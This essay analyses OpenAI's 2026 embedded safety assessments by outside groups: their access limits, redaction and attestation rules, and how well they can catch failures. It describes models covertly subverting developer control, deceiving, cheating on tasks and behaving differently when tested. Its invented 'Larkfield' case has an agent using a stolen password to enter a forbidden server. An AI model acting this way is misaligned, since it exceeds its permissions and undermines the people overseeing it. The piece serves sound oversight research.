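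Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They used OpenAI's devices and had an escort on site. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

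OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore had no way to judge how much was missing.

### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. The four organizations have separate tasks.

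| Assessor | Task | Main access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and correct training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
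| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably test its monitoring again | Saved copies of the model from that run, records of what it did, and monitoring records | Findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models and their written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | A report on released models only |

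(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, which can also teach it to cheat.)

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during in-house use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This scope is sensible because each claim could turn out to be false. Readers of Apollo's verdict on OpenAI's training should know that the work touches on Apollo's own past research, since it earlier helped OpenAI test training methods meant to prevent scheming.

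Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller, six-week project starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

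Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, which matters if the dispute is with the executives. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use, though it will have access to at least one. If that model deceives its users more than any released model does, the public won't learn this, even though the board committee will.

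OpenAI lists disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for conflicts of interest. A cooling-off period usually requires someone to wait before moving between the assessor and the company. A long wait could keep good assessors out, but a short one would let an assessor negotiate for a job at OpenAI while judging its models.

### One bad finding on its way to the public

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most developed rules on how its assessors may use what employees tell them. Under the main terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI attests to it, meaning that OpenAI formally confirms it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

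Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, hosts assessors on these terms. One claim they are checking is that its agents have never tried to get around its controls during in-house use. Over lunch, an engineer mentions the February incident in which an agent used a stolen staff password. Larkfield left that incident out of its quarterly report.

1. *The conversation.* Larkfield chooses which employees the assessors may talk to, though the assessors can suggest names. If the engineer isn't on the list, the assessor has to involve Larkfield before having any substantive conversation. The engineer may decide to drop the subject.
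2. *The records.* The assessor asks for the server's access log. Larkfield can refuse because producing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It can't refuse merely because the log would look bad. It can also point out that February lies outside the agreed period, if it does.
3. *The attestation.* If the assessor can't get the log, she writes one sentence, such as "On 20 February an agent used a staff password to enter a server closed to it", and asks Larkfield to confirm it.
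4. *The redactions.* Before publication, Larkfield can ask the assessors to remove confidential details, such as how the agent found the password, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The assessors can explain how the redactions affect their conclusions.

| What happens to the finding | What readers learn |
|---|---|
| The log confirms it | The event, perhaps without some details |
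| No log, but Larkfield attests | The event, with Larkfield's word for it |
| No log, and Larkfield declines to attest | That Larkfield declined, and that the assessors can't fully support its claim |
| The engineer isn't on the list and drops the subject | Nothing |

A declined attestation is much more useful than ordinary silence because readers know that someone asked the question. As with unravelling, this gives Larkfield a reason to attest to mildly embarrassing facts. How well this works depends on how precisely the assessors may describe the statement Larkfield declined to confirm, because "Larkfield declined one attestation" could refer to a stolen password or a late software update.

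The last row is the most worrying. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers this autumn after disputes that partly concerned their contact with outsiders, so an employee there may well hesitate to approach an assessor. If the employee stays silent, neither redaction marks nor a declined attestation would reveal it. Assessors could make this gap more visible by publishing how many employees they asked to interview, how many the company approved and how many contacted them first.

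Step 2 is also weak because a company that knows where its problems are could agree to a scope that avoids them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims and to particular models and periods. These limits keep the work manageable, but an assessor should ask for the right to follow a lead outside the scope, or at least to publish that it wanted to.

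### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics think OpenAI has broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She argues that interviews and messages help an assessor find out what to ask about. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's September promise "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly.

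Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and gives each of them different terms. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. In October METR had written that outside experimenters should ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

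OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to employees outside the approved list and can get formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

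The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. Whether the narrower access is good enough depends on the question being investigated. To check whether a particular alignment test misses deception, Transluce needs the test, the model and the transcripts, and it has negotiated access to all of them. Slack matters more for checking whether reports are complete, since a message there could be the only trace of an incident that nobody put in a report.

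Developers also have a real reason for caution. CNA reports that AI companies fear embedded assessors could take secrets to rivals. An assessor who works at two developers in the same year would know more about both than almost anyone. That risk could justify escorting assessors, requiring them to use a company laptop and redacting technical detail. It is a weaker reason for letting developers choose which employees may speak to assessors, because an assessor bound to secrecy can keep an interview as confidential as a document.

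Anthropic has gone further, at least on paper, by agreeing in October to open its offices and systems to METR. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes people from several security vendors on the plan. One called it the best news he had seen all week. Another, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, welcomed the access but said that six people could not audit a leading AI developer, because keeping up with what the company produces would take most of their capacity. He recommended judging Anthropic by whether it adds assessors as its models become more capable.

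Krell's worry also applies to OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More access without more time would have given them even more material to read.

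None of the four assessors could have finished by early December, when Transluce was only starting. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot and that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo had already published several limits on its access in November, so the story may describe those rather than a new restriction. The summary from METR and Redwood's summer exercise therefore remains the best example of what OpenAI has let embedded assessors publish. The November terms are more open than those METR and Redwood worked under.

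### Measured against Gujarat

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, experiment | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The plant | A lottery | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Transluce and METR take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Who repeats the assessor's work? | Nobody, as a rule | A second team, on a random sample | Nobody, unless assessors' tasks happen to overlap |
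| Can the measured party end it? | No, the audit is compulsory | No | Yes, by not signing another agreement |
| Who sees the full result? | The regulator | The regulator | For Transluce's work, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Refusing payment solves less of the problem in AI than it would have in Gujarat, because OpenAI still controls next year's access. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, and it will write its first report before the details of that visit are settled. Its staff may be entirely honest, as some of Gujarat's auditors evidently could be under the right rules, but a reader can't tell whether a mild report reflects what they found or caution about losing access.

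A public body could keep a list of qualified assessors and match them to developers, rotating them every year or two. A lottery would be hard to run with four assessors, each good at something different. California's planned register of AI auditors could supply the list. Developers could object to a particular person on security grounds but could not pick the organisation. Developers could also pay into a common fund according to their size, so that groups that can't afford to work unpaid could take part.

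The repeat checks would be easier to copy, and OpenAI could start them without waiting for a law. Suppose an assessor classes 200 transcripts of agents' work as harmless or not, and judges 15 of them too leniently. A second team that rereads a random 10% has about an 80% chance of drawing at least one of the 15 (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The assessor doesn't know which transcripts the second team will draw, so it has a reason to be careful with all of them. Two honest teams will disagree about a transcript more often than two instruments will give different readings for the same chimney, so one mismatch should lead to a discussion and only a pattern should count against the assessor.

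Unlike Gujarat's, OpenAI's arrangement includes a public account of what the assessor couldn't do. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Anyone negotiating with a developer should probably ask for this first, because the other restrictions do much less harm when readers know about them, and then ask that a full copy of the report go to someone who can act on it. A board committee is a better recipient than the team whose work the assessor examined, but it is still part of the organisation under assessment, whereas Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down.

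### Which failures an assessor can catch

Embedded assessors are well placed to catch a report that contradicts the company's records. They can compare a published incident list with the logs, rerun a test that got a suspiciously low score, or see that an alignment test was too easy. They can also examine saved copies of a model from different stages of training to find out when cheating began, which nobody can do with the released product. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, records of its everyday work inside the company may show how it acts when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

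Outside assessors are much less likely to catch something nobody recorded. If Larkfield's server had kept no access log, the only evidence of the agent's intrusion would have been a colleague's memory. Assessors also can't see decisions that executives make in meetings without them, such as releasing a model despite a warning, unless someone writes down the reason or agrees to an interview.

Outside assessors can't vouch for a developer's monitoring after they leave. A six-week visit covers about a ninth of a year, and although assessors can read older records, the developer can change its monitoring the week after they go. The monitoring can also change during the visit. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, and their summary didn't become public until 22 October.
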